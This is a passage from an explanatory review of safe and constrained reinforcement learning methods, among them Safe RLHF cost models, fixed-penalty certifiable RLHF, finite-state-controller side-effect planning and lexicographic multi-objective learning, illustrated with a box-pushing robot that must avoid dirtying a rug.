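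The rectified cost produced the highest share of safe answers in every comparison. The cost model's figures are probably too favourable, because the same model supplied the costs during training. GPT-4's figures are lower, partly because it judged answers to mostly different prompts. By GPT-4's count, more than a quarter of the best model's answers were unsafe, so the penalty on each answer was far from a guarantee that the answer would be safe.

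### A penalty that stays fixed

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the adjustable multiplier altogether. They maximise

*J*ᴿ − λ · max(*J*ᶜ, 0)

where *J*ᴿ is the average reward, *J*ᶜ is the average cost minus the limit, and λ is fixed. The penalty applies only to the part of the average cost above the limit. For a robot with a limit of zero, this is simply the weighted sum, because the side-effect penalty is never negative. A fixed λ of 2 would therefore take the clean routes on the first two floors, and E on the third instead of failing to find a solution.

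A large enough λ keeps violations small. Suppose every trip takes between 10 and 20 steps and some route meets the limit. Breaking the limit can then save at most 10 steps. If λ is 20, the average penalty can exceed the limit by at most 0.5, because 20 times any larger excess would be more than the 10 steps that could be saved.

Pandit and colleagues state the general result that the violation is at most ε if λ is at least *R*max/ε, where no reward exceeds *R*max in absolute value. If rewards can be negative as well as positive, breaking the limit can gain up to twice *R*max, so λ would have to be twice as large. In their experiments they chose a moderate λ by trial rather than calculating it from *R*max, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover the models they trained. The rule also limits only the average, so one answer can still compensate for another. They argue that enforcing the limit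 on every answer would make training brittle.

Pandit and colleagues also object to the cost model in *Safe RLHF*, which learns partly from comparisons. When two answers are both harmless, the person comparing them must still pick one as more harmful, and the model learns to give it the higher cost. Similarly, an owner who had to say whether B or C did more damage might pick C, though both left the rug clean. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe". Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer's cost into the unsafe range.

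Counting alone doesn't establish this, because the *Safe RLHF* formula includes both labels every time it compares a pair, so ten comparisons come with twenty label terms. Comparisons and labels also don't have to conflict, since costs of −3 for B and −1 for C agree with the owner's choice and still mark both routes as harmless. The false difference does matter for a robot that puts side effects first, because it would always prefer B to C on damage, even if C were shorter. Rectifying the costs would set both to zero and remove the difference.

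However, the cost model performed badly in their tests. It classified only 94 of 1,000 answers from the *Safe RLHF* chatbot as safe. A classifier that Pandit and colleagues had trained directly on "safe" and "unsafe" labels classified 786 as safe, and experts agreed on 714 of those. The cost model rejected at least 628 harmless answers. In a separate comparison on 1,172 prompts, people judged the new chatbot's answer less harmful 677 times and the older chatbot's 455 times.

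These results don't show that comparisons were the cause. The new classifier also had different training data, which deliberately included harmless answers with alarming words, and the older model seemed to react to such words. *Safe RLHF* found the opposite, since training reduced harm much less when a plain classifier replaced the paper's own cost model. An experiment that changed only the type of label would help settle this.

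### Damage that builds up

The rules so far give each action or answer its own penalty, but some damage depends on what happened before. The owner may not mind one dirty corner but does mind a rug that is dirty all over. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a version of the box and rug example in which the damage is mild if the trip dirties up to a quarter of the rug and severe if it dirties more.

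The robot learns from complete trips that a person has labelled as causing no damage, mild damage or severe damage. It fits a finite state controller, a model that moves between a few internal states during the trip and predicts the label at the end. With 75 training trips and eight internal states, the controller predicted the right label for 91.4% of new trips. With only four states, its accuracy was 67%.

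The planner then combines two of the rules by maximising the task reward subject to a slack on the task and a separate limit on how often each kind of damage occurs. It calculates the best policy with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under limits, and must be given a model of how the environment responds to each action in advance.

Unlike the earlier method from Saisubramanian's group, the planner can use all its slack in one decision. Srivastava and colleagues show the difference in a tiny room where the slack is 5 and wrapping the box in a protective sheet has a cost of 5. The new planner has the robot wrap the box. The earlier method multiplies the slack by 1 − γ for each decision. When γ is 0.99, that leaves only 0.05, too little to wrap the box, so the robot dirties the rug even with a perfect model of the damage.

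On a 15 × 15 grid, when any push across the rug counted as damage, a robot that ignored side effects caused damage in 97% of trips. The earlier method did no better, even with the right penalties and a slack of 25% of the task cost. The new planner caused none with a slack of 20% or 25%. It also caused none when the damage built up over the trip.

The earlier method performed much worse here than its own experiments had suggested. The difference probably comes from the higher γ and a protective action that greatly reduces reward in a single step.

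With a slack of 15% and a damage limit of zero, the new planner found no solution in the box-pushing world. A robot with a slack of 4 and a zero limit would also find no solution on the owner's second and third floors. Someone then has to decide which limit to relax. The researchers also leave noisy training data to future work, so nobody knows how the controller would perform when an owner labels a trip "severe" because it was slow.

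### Learning a strict order

A strict order always has a solution, because it doesn't require the designer to know what is possible in the room. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms that learn to follow such an order by trial and error. Some of them learn a separate value function *Q*ᵢ for each objective, which predicts the total reward on that objective after each action. To choose an action, the robot takes the objectives in order and keeps only the actions within a small tolerance τ of the best on each, much as the slack method does.

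After each action it updates the predictions:

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) · *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + α · (*R*ᵢ + γ · max *Q*ᵢ(*s′*, *a′*))

This is ordinary Q-learning, except that the maximum covers only the actions that the more important objectives allow. A robot that puts avoiding side effects first therefore never bases its travel-time estimate on a shortcut across the rug that it isn't going to take.

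The tolerance is necessary because learned values are never exactly equal. Suppose the robot estimated B's penalty at 0.1 and C's at 0.05. Without a tolerance, it would take C and waste six steps. With a tolerance of 0.5, it would treat them as equally clean and take B.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to the right policy if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between two actions' values. The smallest gap presumably excludes exact ties, since lower priorities matter only when actions tie. In general, nobody can know this gap in advance. With a larger tolerance, the eventual loss on the most important objective is still at most τ/(1 − γ).

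Their other algorithms adjust the policy directly. To improve the second objective, the robot solves

maximise *K*₂(θ) subject to *K*₁(θ) ≥ *k*₁ − τ

Here *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the robot's performance on the two objectives with policy settings θ, and *k*₁ is the best performance it has reached on the first. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint. The priority order becomes a constraint whose limit the robot finds for itself. On the third floor, it would discover that the lowest penalty is 2, and then look for the fastest route with that penalty. The robot can work on both objectives at the same time by learning about them at different speeds.

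The researchers compared their algorithms with three constrained methods in simulated worlds, where safety came first and performance second. The results were mixed:

- In a pole-balancing task with a safe zone for the cart, most of the methods learned to be fairly safe, and the value-based learner earned the most reward among them.
- On a grid with unsafe squares and random slips, the same learner was the safest but earned no reward at all. The two policy-based learners were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more.
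- At a busy road junction, every method had about as many collisions as a driver acting at random, though their rewards still increased.

The grid shows a danger of putting side effects first. Leaving the box where it is has a penalty of zero, so if that counts as an option, a robot on the third floor would choose it over both A and E. At the junction, the learners improved the second objective when they couldn't improve the first. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but a designer who put safety first wouldn't want a car that reaches its destination more often while still crashing about as often as a random driver. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during training, so the robot may dirty the rug many times before it learns not to.

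### Thresholds and slack in learned values

A strict order lets the robot take any amount of time to avoid a speck of dirt. Designers therefore often relax it with a slack or with a threshold, such as "within 15 steps", beyond which further improvement has no value. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, show that both methods can fail when the robot learns values for individual actions.

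Their example is a maze in which reaching the goal comes first and avoiding bad tiles comes second. The only task reward is at the goal. In the rug example, suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the box, with γ at 0.95 and a threshold of 1. At the start of route B, delivery has a discounted value of only 0.51, because the reward is 14 steps away. Every action before the final push falls below the threshold, so the robot always tries to deliver sooner, ignores the rug and takes route A.

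Lowering the threshold to 0.5 creates the opposite problem. Any position from which the robot could deliver the box within 14 steps now counts as good enough, so the robot can wander on clean floor forever without delivering it. Without discounting, this can happen anywhere in the room. The problem arises because the values cover only what the robot could do next, while the owner's threshold applies to the whole trip, including the steps already taken.

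Slack has a similar fault if the robot may use the full amount at every decision, because the small losses add up. Multiplying the slack by 1 − γ prevents this, but Tercan and Prabhu point out that the resulting slack is usually too small to express what people want. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem only because they keep to an almost strict priority order.

Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the whole policy instead. The robot improves the most important objective until that objective reaches its threshold. It then improves the next one, but only with changes that shouldn't make the earlier one worse. They tested this in small mazes, with ten training runs for each order of priorities. When avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, seven runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding bad tiles second, only four did.

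This is progress, because the older methods fail in these settings, but a designer couldn't rely on a method that fails in three to six runs out of ten on a maze of a few tiles. The planner by Srivastava and colleagues avoids this problem by applying the slack and the damage limits to the whole job. It can do so only because it starts with a model of how the room works, which a robot without one has to learn by trial and error.
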